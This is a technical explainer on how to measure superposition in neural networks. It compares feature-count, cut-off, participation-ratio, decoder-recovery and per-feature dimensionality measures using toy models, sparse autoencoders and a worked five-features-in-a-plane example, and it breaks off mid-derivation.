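# Measuring how much superposition a trained neural network uses

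## What it means for a network to use superposition

A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers, layer by layer, computing each list from earlier ones. A language model produces one such list for every fragment of text at every layer. The numbers are called activations, the list is an activation vector, and its length $m$ is the width of the layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They want to know which features, or properties of the input, an activation vector represents, such as whether the text is in French or mentions a dog. A network uses superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions.

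*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. It is harder to determine how much superposition a large network uses. Researchers have proposed several quantities that do not all measure the same thing, though nearly all of them assume the same account of what an activation vector is made of.

### Features as directions

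Suppose a layer represents $d$ features. On a given input, feature $i$ has a value $f_i$, which is zero when the property is absent. It also has a feature direction $w_i$, a vector of $m$ numbers that stays the same from input to input. In the additive model, the activation vector is the sum of the feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d = Wf$$

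Here $W$ is the $m \times d$ matrix whose columns are the feature directions. For a French text about a dog, $h$ is the French direction times the French value, plus the dog direction times the dog value, plus the corresponding product for each other active feature. Working out whether a text is in French may take a lot of nonlinear computation, and only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, is a weighted sum.

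There is decent evidence that networks represent features as directions. In the best-known example, the vector a model assigns to "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near the one for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect this. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction.

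The additive model is an assumption, and its strongest form is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version has counterexamples. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version has not been refuted, mostly because hardly any finding could refute it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) keeps the sum but allows some of its terms to be curved or multidimensional. Anyone counting features then has to decide whether the circle of weekdays counts as one feature, two (one per dimension), or seven (one per day).

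The choice of feature also affects whether a representation looks linear. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (weighted sums fitted to predict a property from the activations) could tell black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but could tell "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last, though they admit it is slightly circular.

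### More directions than dimensions

To read feature $i$ back from an activation vector, the simplest decoder takes the inner product of $h$ with $w_i$: multiply matching entries and add up. If the feature directions have length one, the result is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The term $f_i$ is the value we want. The sum after it is interference, the false signal that other active features produce because their directions overlap with $w_i$. The Gram matrix, $G = W^{\top}W$, contains the inner products between all pairs of directions, so it shows every pair of features that can interfere under this decoder.

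Interference vanishes when all the directions are at right angles, but a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ such directions. If the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives exponential growth even when a linear decoder must be able to read every feature. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews bounds showing that if one fixed linear decoder must work on every allowed input, the layer's width has to grow nearly with the square of the number of features active together.

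Sparsity matters because a feature interferes with others only on inputs where it is active. If each feature is inactive on most inputs, false signals are rare and seldom add up. A nonlinear decoder can then remove many of the small ones that remain.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built the smallest network in which this trade-off can occur. It compresses $d$ feature values into $m$ dimensions, then estimates the original values from the compressed ones.

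The experimenters generate the values themselves. Each $f_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list of values by $W$ to get an activation vector $h = Wf$ with only $m$ entries. It then multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias $b$ (one adjustable constant per feature), and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

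$$\hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wf + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error $\sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ weights the error on feature $i$. Because the experimenters define the features themselves, they can inspect how the trained network represents each one. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and a column of length near zero means that the network does not represent that feature.

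A network with two dimensions for five features of unequal importance represents more of them as the features become sparser. When the features are always active, it represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair have exactly opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

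The ReLU is essential for superposition in this network. When Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without it, the network represented only the $m$ most important features at every sparsity level, with no superposition. In a purely linear network, overlap between features always adds more error than representing an extra feature removes. With a ReLU, negative interference on an inactive feature causes no error, because the ReLU sets the reading to zero, the correct value. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

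This work has produced two formal definitions, which disagree on edge cases. Elhage and colleagues say a representation exhibits superposition if $W^{\top}W$ is not invertible. This test works only if $W$ leaves out the dropped features, since a column of zeros also makes $W^{\top}W$ non-invertible. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, instead require that every feature in the set overlap with at least one other and that some decoder recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Two features at 60 degrees to each other in a three-dimensional layer meet both of their conditions, although the layer has more dimensions than features and $W^{\top}W$ is invertible. "Superposition" usually has the narrower meaning of more features than dimensions. But the recovery condition is worth keeping, because fitting a hundred directions into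 a plane does not show that a network could recover a hundred values from them.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Interest in superposition grew out of the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A neuron here is one coordinate of the activation vector. The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons with short descriptions written by GPT-4. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons had a description that captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

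Superposition would explain this, because if features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to carry more than one feature. But the number of polysemantic neurons does not measure superposition, as a two-neuron example shows.

Let one feature be "the text is in French" and the other "the text mentions a dog", with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neuron 1 responds only to French and neuron 2 only to dogs. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. They become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the two neurons have the activations

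- neuron 1: 0.71 × French − 0.71 × dog
- neuron 2: 0.71 × French + 0.71 × dog

Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there is still no superposition, because the two features have orthogonal directions in a two-dimensional space. The inner product of these directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so reading one feature produces no false signal from the other. Turning the space back by 45 degrees restores the original neurons.

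Real networks can have polysemantic coordinates without superposition. In some parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, no operation singles out individual coordinates. The main example is the residual stream, the running vector that successive layers add to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that polysemantic coordinates should be expected there even without superposition. In layers that apply a function such as a ReLU to each neuron separately, the coordinates have a special status, and training somewhat favours features that line up with them. Even in these layers, polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists rotation, accidents of training, and noise that pushes a network towards redundant encoding. The research note adds the example of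 a small network trained to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$. Its neurons respond to combinations such as $x + y$, so they look polysemantic to anyone testing $x$ and $y$ one at a time, though the problem has only two dimensions.

A measure of superposition has to be based on the feature directions, because rotating the space changes the neurons' responses but not the inner products between those directions.

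### Sparse autoencoders

We can read the feature directions directly from the toy model, but nobody knows the features of a language model or their directions. Researchers usually estimate them by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network, on the language model's activations.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the additive model. If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large unknown stock, then it should be possible to find the stock by looking for directions that rebuild every vector from a few terms. They run a language model on a body of text and save the activation vectors from one layer. The SAE turns each vector $h$ into a longer list of non-negative numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

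$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2 + \dots + z_K u_K$$

Each $u_k$ is a learned direction, and together the $K$ directions form the dictionary. Training lowers the sum of two terms:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_K|)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes total activity, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Newer SAEs achieve sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K'$ largest entries for each input, with $K'$ chosen in advance, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero.

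The researcher also chooses the dictionary width, $K$, and usually makes it far larger than $m$. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 dictionary entries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs with about 16,000 to a million entries for the Gemma 3 models. For most purposes, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends an SAE with 262,000 entries, of which about 30 to 60 (one or two in every ten thousand) are active at a time.

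McDougall and colleagues call these entries latents to distinguish them from the features that the language model is supposed to represent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and stress that SAEs are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, so whether they recover a particular set of features must be tested separately. On synthetic data with 128 planted features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 entries per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

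Individual latents also vary in how well they can be described. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the first five latents of one dictionary, then checked how well each description predicted the latent's activity on other text. The correlation was 0.55 for "Words beginning with 'w'" but −0.11 for "Actions performed by a subject or object", which made the second description useless. A wider dictionary may also split one latent into several narrower ones, so the number of latents can't simply be taken as the number of features. An SAE's latents are candidate features, and any measure that takes its directions or activities from an SAE depends on how good those candidates are.

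### Five features in a plane

The measures differ, so it helps to try them on a small example, the pentagon from the toy model, which has $d = 5$ features in $m = 2$ dimensions. The five feature directions all have length one, and neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart.

| Direction | Coordinates | with $w_1$ | with $w_2$ | with $w_3$ | with $w_4$ | with $w_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
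| $w_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| $w_2$ | (0.309, 0.951) | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| $w_3$ | (−0.809, 0.588) | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| $w_4$ | (−0.809, −0.588) | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| $w_5$ | (0.309, −0.951) | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

The five columns on the right are the Gram matrix. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an inner product of 0.309, and two more distant directions at 144 degrees, with an inner product of −0.809. No two of the five directions are at right angles, so every feature interferes with every other.

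The pentagon's five directions are also evenly spread in a stronger sense. When they are projected onto any line through the centre, the squares of the projections add up to 2.5, so no part of the plane is more crowded than another. The five directions also add up to zero. If all five features were active at the same strength, the activation vector would be (0, 0), the same as if none were active, and no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

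Elhage and colleagues obtained this shape, a regular pentagon, by training a network on five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs. The trained directions are not exactly one unit long, because a small negative bias cuts off the positive interference between neighbours and the lengths adjust to compensate. Setting every length to one simplifies the arithmetic without changing the angles.

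### What a measure might be measuring

"How much superposition does this layer use?" could mean how many features the layer represents, how crowded they are, or how much the crowding hurts the network's performance. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The number of features in a space does not determine how crowded each one is. Three features can share two dimensions as an equilateral triangle, where each direction overlaps moderately with both of the others, so all three are equally crowded. They can also form an antipodal pair plus a third feature with a dimension to itself, in which case all of the overlap is between the two paired features.

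The error from superposition can change even when the number of features and their crowding stay fixed. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in a single dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$. Each feature independently takes the value 1 with probability $p$ and is otherwise 0. The activation is $f_1 - f_2$, and a ReLU decoder recovers the first feature from a positive activation and the second from a negative one. The decoder fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, because they cancel and it outputs zero for both.

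There are two features here, and their overlap is as large as it can be, whatever the value of $p$. But the ReLU decoder fails to recover a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 1% when $p$ is 0.01 and 43% when $p$ is 0.3. The expected total squared error is $2p^2$, against $p$ for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always reads the other as absent, so sharing the dimension gives less error whenever $p$ is below one half. A linear decoder loses half of each feature's variance at every value of $p$, so testing this layer with a linear probe would show a large loss that a ReLU decoder largely avoids.

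Interference can help when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia corpus, leaving out common function words and treating the presence of each word in a passage as a feature. The autoencoders arranged the months in a circle, with seasonal words near the months they occur with. When "December" is active, its overlap with "Christmas" raises the reading for "Christmas", which more often than not brings that reading closer to the correct value. In the extreme case, the feature values vary in no more than $m$ independent patterns, and a linear decoder can recover all of them exactly. For example, five features that vary in only two such patterns can overlap in a plane without causing any reconstruction error.

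## Counting represented features per dimension

The most direct measure of superposition is features per dimension, the number of features $d$ divided by the layer's width $m$. The pentagon has five features in two dimensions, so its ratio is 2.5. It is hard to decide which features to count in $d$. In the toy model, the experimenter chooses how many features the data contain, but the network may drop most of them. A network with 30 dimensions trained on 400 features has $d/m = 13.3$ whether it represents 30 of them or all 400. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the raw ratio as a count of candidate directions.

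A count that describes the network must include only the features it represents. To decide whether the network represents a feature, researchers have used the length of the feature's direction vector or how well a decoder recovers the feature's value. These two methods can give widely different counts for the same weights.

### Adding up squared lengths

When feature $i$ is the only active one, the toy model's decoder reads $w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i$, before the bias and the ReLU. This equals $f_i$ only if the direction has length one. Training therefore pushes the directions of represented features towards length one, and those of dropped features shrink towards zero. The squared lengths then add up to roughly the number of represented features. Their sum is the squared Frobenius norm of $W$, which is also the sum of the squares of all its entries:

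$$\lVert W \rVert_F^2 = \lVert w_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert w_2 \rVert^2 + \dots + \lVert w_d \rVert^2$$

Elhage and colleagues use this count upside down, as dimensions per feature:

$$D^* = \frac{m}{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features and varied the sparsity. As the features became sparser, $D^*$ (the number of dimensions divided by the sum of the features' squared lengths) fell, but it plateaued at 1 and 1/2. At 1, the squared lengths add up to 30, or one feature per dimension. At 1/2, they add up to 60, and the weights showed that the features had formed antipodal pairs, one pair per dimension. The networks kept this arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. As long as the data contained many more features than the layer had dimensions, adding features to the data changed almost nothing, and doubling the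 width doubled the number of features learned.

$D^*$ is an average, so different arrangements of features can give the same value. Thirty antipodal pairs fit 60 features in 30 dimensions, which gives 1/2, but so do ten features with a dimension each plus ten pentagons in the other 20 dimensions. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the share of a dimension that each feature has.

The squared-length count is sensible when the features are never inactive. Such a network doesn't favour individual features, and it represents 30 arbitrary combinations of all 400. If the lengths are equal, each feature direction has a squared length of 30/400, or 0.075, so no feature is represented in the ordinary sense. The squared lengths still add up to 30, the number of independent quantities the layer stores.

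The weakness of $D^*$ is that it depends on the scale of $W$. Doubling every entry multiplies $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ by four and divides $D^*$ by four, although every angle between feature directions stays the same. Training prevents this in the toy model because the decoder reuses $W$, so doubling $W$ would make the decoder's readings four times too large. Most networks have separate weights for writing a value and reading it, so nothing fixes the scale. Elhage and colleagues point this out for another of their toy models, which computes absolute values. Multiplying all the weights into a neuron by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes a count based on the incoming weights.

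Even in the original toy model, the scale of $W$ is fixed only by the requirement that the decoder recover exact feature values. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, require the same decoder only to show which features are active. Multiplying $W$ by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and the bias by $\alpha$, for any positive $\alpha$, multiplies every output by $\alpha$, so the same features come out as active. Under their criterion, a solution can therefore be rescaled to give any positive value of $D^*$.

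The pentagon shows a milder form of the problem. If all its feature vectors have length one, $\lVert W \rVert_F^2 = 5$, so $D^* = 2/5 = 0.4$, or 2.5 features per dimension. But a trained pentagon has longer vectors, which make up for its negative bias. If each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network must reproduce a single active feature exactly, each vector has length 1.20 and the bias is −0.447. The squared lengths then add up to 7.24, which gives $D^* = 0.28$, or 3.6 features per dimension, even though there are still five features pointing in the same five directions.

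Bereska and colleagues use the inverse of $D^*$ as a baseline because it was the only weight-based measure available for their toy models, but they note that it was meant for equally important features and not as a general measure of superposition. For an SAE whose directions all have length one, the squared-length count would equal the dictionary width.

### Counting directions above a cut-off

A simple alternative is to call a feature represented if its direction is longer than some minimum. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, set the minimum at 1/2 and report the fraction of features that exceed it:

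$$\phi_{1/2} = \frac{\text{number of features with } \lVert w_i \rVert > 1/2}{d}$$

Multiplying this fraction by $d/m$ gives features per dimension.

In one experiment, toy models with $m$ = 10 to 100 dimensions were trained on $d$ = 1,000 features, some much more common than others. Varying the weight decay changed the amount of superposition without changing the data. Weight decay is a term in the training rule that normally shrinks every weight a little at each step, but in this experiment negative values pulled every feature direction towards length one. With strong positive weight decay, the fraction of features represented was close to $m/d$, or about one feature per dimension. With negative weight decay, it was close to 1, so a model with 10 dimensions represented about 1,000 features, or 100 per dimension.

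Under weak superposition, moving the cut-off to 0.3 or 0.7 would barely change the count, because most features have lengths near 0 or 1. A test that did not rely on lengths also supported the count. If a network represents the counted features perfectly and ignores the others, its error should equal the sum of the ignored features' average squared values. The measured errors under weak superposition were close to this prediction but slightly higher.

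Under strong superposition the same prediction fails. Every feature counts as represented, so the predicted error is almost zero, but the real error is not, because the directions overlap. The lengths still have two humps, but these now lie on either side of 1, with the more common features above it. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second cut-off at 1 and call the features above it strongly represented. There are about $m^2/2$ of them, up to the total of 1,000. At a width of $m = 10$, that would be about 50 features, or 5 per dimension, compared with 100 per dimension using the cut-off at 1/2.

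The higher count includes features that are barely distinguishable in the network. Liu and colleagues found large overlaps among the weakly represented features, and in some networks the average squared overlap was near 1, meaning that the directions nearly coincided or were nearly opposite. Negative weight decay also pulls every direction towards length one, whether or not the feature helps reduce the network's error, so a length near one is weaker evidence that a feature is represented here than in an ordinary toy model. For language models, Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature and rely on even weaker evidence, that no direction has length zero.

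*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses a lower cut-off of 0.01 in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. A feature with a direction of length 0.1 would count as represented under this cut-off but as dropped under Liu and colleagues' cut-off. By itself, such a feature would give a reading of 1% of its true value.

In Elimadi's experiment, the data had 30 features with large values and 70 with small ones. Some networks had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, in which half of the training objective came from inputs altered to increase the network's error. At the two highest sparsity levels, the networks with ordinary training represented all 100 features, or 5 per dimension. Those with adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small ones, leaving 1.5 per dimension. The evidence that those 70 were dropped is convincing, because a direction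 shorter than the cut-off of 0.01 carries practically nothing. The figure of 5 is less certain, because a feature could pass such a low cut-off and still be useless.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, avoid a cut-off altogether. They count represented features with a participation ratio, a formula for the effective number of equal parts in an unequal collection:

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^4}$$

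If $k$ directions have the same length and the rest have length zero, then $r = k$. Multiplying $W$ by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so $r$ does not depend on scale. Short directions add only a fraction to $r$. If one direction of the pentagon shrinks to 0.6 while the others keep length one, $r$ is 4.6, the squared-length count is 4.36, and counting the directions longer than 1/2 still gives 5.

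Guo and colleagues trained toy models on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active at a time on average. The distribution of lengths had two peaks in narrow networks and only one in wide networks, because the wide networks represented every feature. The ratio $r/m$ was above 1 at every width they tried, and was highest near the smallest width at which the networks represented every feature.

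That peak complicates comparisons between widths. Once a network represents all 10,000 features, each added dimension lowers the number of features per dimension. A wide layer may therefore score lower than a narrow one just because there are no more features to represent.

### Counting the features a decoder can recover

A feature's direction can be long even when the feature can't be read reliably. Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, solved the toy model exactly for two features in one dimension, without the bias. When the features are often active and both are important, the best solution can give them nearly the same direction, with $w_1 \approx w_2 \approx 0.71$. The layer then stores only their sum. If each feature is independently on or off, an activation of 0.71 means that one feature is on, but no decoder can determine which. The squared lengths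 add up to 1, and the participation ratio and the cut-off at 1/2 both give 2, even though neither feature can be read reliably.

Shi and colleagues propose a count based on recovery. They score a decoder's estimate $\hat{f}_i$ of feature $i$ by the share of the feature's variance that it explains:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2}{\text{variance of } f_i}$$

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average value scores 0. In McGrath's example, with on/off features, the best possible score is 1/2.

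To use this as a count, one first has to choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a class of decoders, such as linear decoders or linear decoders followed by a ReLU. The packing degree is then

$$\kappa_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{m} \times \text{size of the largest acceptable set of features}$$

A set of features is acceptable if it meets the overlap and recovery conditions in Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition. A single decoder from the class must score at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on every feature. The score is an average over inputs, so the packing degree also depends on how often features are active and which ones occur together.

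The choice of decoder matters a lot in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$. When each feature is independently on with probability $p$, a ReLU decoder achieves $R^2 = 1 - p/(1-p)$. If $p$ is below about 4.8%, both features pass with a tolerance of 0.05, so the packing degree is 2.

The best linear decoder scores 1/2 however rare the features are, since that is the squared correlation between either feature and the activation. Neither feature passes at any tolerance below 1/2, so the packing degree is 0. The same weights and data therefore give a packing degree of 2 or 0, depending on the decoder. Prieto and colleagues call this case non-linear superposition, as opposed to linear superposition, where a linear decoder is enough.

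A linear decoder could not have done much better with any other directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the error of any linear decoder when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This bound implies that the scores of all the features add up to at most $m$, so with a tolerance of 0.05, a linear decoder can recover at most about 1.05 features per dimension. A linear count well above that suggests that the features are correlated.

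Because features must overlap to be counted, the packing degree can understate how many features a layer represents. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has an antipodal pair in one and a single feature in the other. If the paired features are rare enough, a ReLU decoder can recover all three, which makes 1.5 features per dimension. But the single feature overlaps with nothing, so it can't belong to an acceptable set, and the packing degree is 2/2, or 1. A layer with no overlap has a packing degree of 0 even if every feature in it can be read perfectly. A packing degree above 1 shows that a layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions, but this may also be true of a layer with a packing degree of 1 or less.

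Shi and colleagues separately measure whether the overlap is worth having. Their measure, the superposition benefit, is the lowest total squared error achievable with non-overlapping directions in a layer of the same width, minus the lowest error that any decoder in the class can achieve with the given directions. A positive value means that overlap reduces the error.

In the example with two features, the best layer without overlap stores one feature exactly and always guesses the average, $p$, for the other. Its total error is $p(1-p)$. With the directions $+1$ and $-1$, the best decoder knows both values whenever the activation is $1$ or $-1$. When it is 0, the features are either both off or both on, and the decoder's best guess is a small positive number. For $p$ up to 1/2, a ReLU decoder with a suitable bias can do all this. Subtracting the two errors gives

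$$\text{benefit} = \frac{p(1-p)(1-2p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The benefit is about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, peaks at about 0.086 when $p$ is 18%, and falls to zero when $p$ is 50%. The packing degree is 2 when $p$ is 1%. When $p$ is 18%, the best decoder leaves about 21% of each feature's variance unexplained, so the packing degree is 0 with a tolerance of 0.05. Overlap therefore saves the most error here when neither feature meets the standard for recovery. Very rare features are easy to recover, but dropping one of them would have added little error. For a linear decoder, the benefit is zero at every value of $p$.

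The number of recoverable features per dimension also depends on which inputs are allowed. For example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red and a salmon pink then produce the same activation vector. If every colour must contain at most two of the three components, salmon pink is excluded and a decoder can recover the remaining colours. Under that restriction, the three directions support 1.5 recoverable features per dimension.

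They also prove recovery guarantees, which depend heavily on whether a decoder must succeed on nearly all inputs or on every one. For on/off features in random combinations, with evenly spread directions that overlap only slightly, a ReLU decoder can identify the active features with high probability when up to about $m/\log d$ are active on average. If it must work for every combination of a given size, their guarantee covers only about $\sqrt{m}$ active features, up to a constant factor. The packing degree is closer to the more lenient standard because it averages over inputs.

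### Recovering the pentagon's features

Adding up lengths gave 2.5 features per dimension for the pentagon. Whether five features can be recovered from the plane depends on the decoder and on how often the features are active. Suppose each feature is independently on or off, and the tolerance is 0.05.

A suitable ReLU decoder takes the inner product with each direction, subtracts 0.309, sets negative results to zero and divides by 0.691. It is exact when at most one feature is on. It fails when two features 144 degrees apart are on together. Their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction between them, so the decoder outputs 0 for both active features and 0.45 for the inactive feature between them.

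| Decoder | $R^2$, features on 1% of the time | $R^2$, features on 5% of the time | Packing degree at 1% | Packing degree at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear decoder | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU decoder described above | 0.97 | 0.87 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Lookup table | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At 5%, no other choice of weights and bias brings a ReLU decoder up to 0.95. To read the two active features correctly, the decoder would have to give a high reading at a point between the origin and the third direction and readings near zero at both ends, which a weighted sum followed by a ReLU cannot do.

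The lookup table lists the activation vector for each of the 32 on/off combinations. Only two combinations share a vector, all five on and all five off, and at these rates all five features are almost never on together. This works only if every value is exactly 0 or 1. If values can be anything from 0 to 1, as in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, two non-adjacent features at full strength produce the same activation vector as the feature between them at a strength of 0.618, and even an unrestricted decoder cannot determine from the vector alone which occurred.

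## Feature dimensionality: the share of a dimension each feature gets

Features per dimension is an average over a whole layer, so it cannot distinguish a set of antipodal pairs from a mixture of pentagons and features with a dimension each. To tell such cases apart, Elhage and colleagues defined a quantity for each feature separately, its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

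Here $\hat{w}_i = w_i / \lVert w_i \rVert$ is the feature's direction rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all $d$ features, including $i$ itself.

The numerator is the squared length of $w_i$, which in the toy model is near 1 for a represented feature and near 0 for a dropped one. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of every feature direction onto the line through $w_i$, which is roughly the number of features that share that line. Feature $i$ itself contributes $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ to the sum, the same as the numerator, so $D_i$ is at most 1. It reaches 1 only if $w_i$ is at right angles to every other direction.

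A month later, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied the same quantity under the name capacity. Their formula looks different, but multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ turns one into the other:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2 \, \lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\lVert w_i \rVert^2 \sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2} = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

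For a direction of length zero this gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the value to 0.

The second form divides the square of the diagonal entry in row $i$ of the Gram matrix by the sum of the squares of the whole row. Because it uses only the Gram matrix, rotating the space doesn't change the result. Multiplying $W$ by a constant doesn't change it either, since the numerator and denominator scale by the same factor, but it does change $D^*$.

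### Working out the shares

A feature at right angles to all others has a row with a single nonzero entry, so $D_i = 1$. In an antipodal pair, the row is 1 and −1, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each row of the pentagon's Gram matrix contains 1, two entries of 0.309 and two of −0.809:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2} = \frac{1}{2.5} = \frac{2}{5}$$

The five shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions. A trained pentagon, with directions of length 1.20, has the same shares, although its $D^*$ is 0.28 instead of 0.4.

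| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orthogonal directions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 3 |
| Triangle plus antipodal pair at right angles to it | 5 | 3 | 2/3 (triangle), 1/2 (pair) | 3 |

When Elhage and colleagues plotted $D_i$ for every feature in their 30-dimensional networks, the points clustered at the fractions between 0 and 1 in this table. Five mutually repelling points on a sphere settle into a triangular bipyramid, with a triangle around the equator and a point at each pole. Features in this arrangement had values of 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the poles, because the two groups occupy perpendicular subspaces, as in the last row. Elhage and colleagues had half expected a cluster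 at 3/5, the average for five features in three dimensions. An average over the layer would not have shown these two separate values. They suspect that such tidy shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model.

The shares also change sensibly when the features have unequal lengths. If one vector of the pentagon shrinks to length 0.6, its own share falls from 0.40 to 0.19. The shares of its two neighbours rise slightly to 0.41, and those of the other two features, which are farther away but overlap with it more, rise to 0.48. The five shares now total 1.97.

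### Why the total cannot exceed the rank

Scherlis and colleagues proved that the shares add up to at most the rank of $W$, the number of independent directions among its columns. The rank is at most $m$, so the average share is at most $m/d$.

Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives $w_i \cdot h = \sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j) f_j$. The covariance of this reading with $f_i$ is $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$, and its variance is $\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. Their squared correlation is therefore $D_i$, so $D_i$ is the fraction of the feature's variance that the suitably rescaled reading explains.

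The best linear decoder may read along some other direction, so it explains a fraction $\ell_i$ that is at least as large:

$$D_i \le \ell_i = w_i^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}w_i$$

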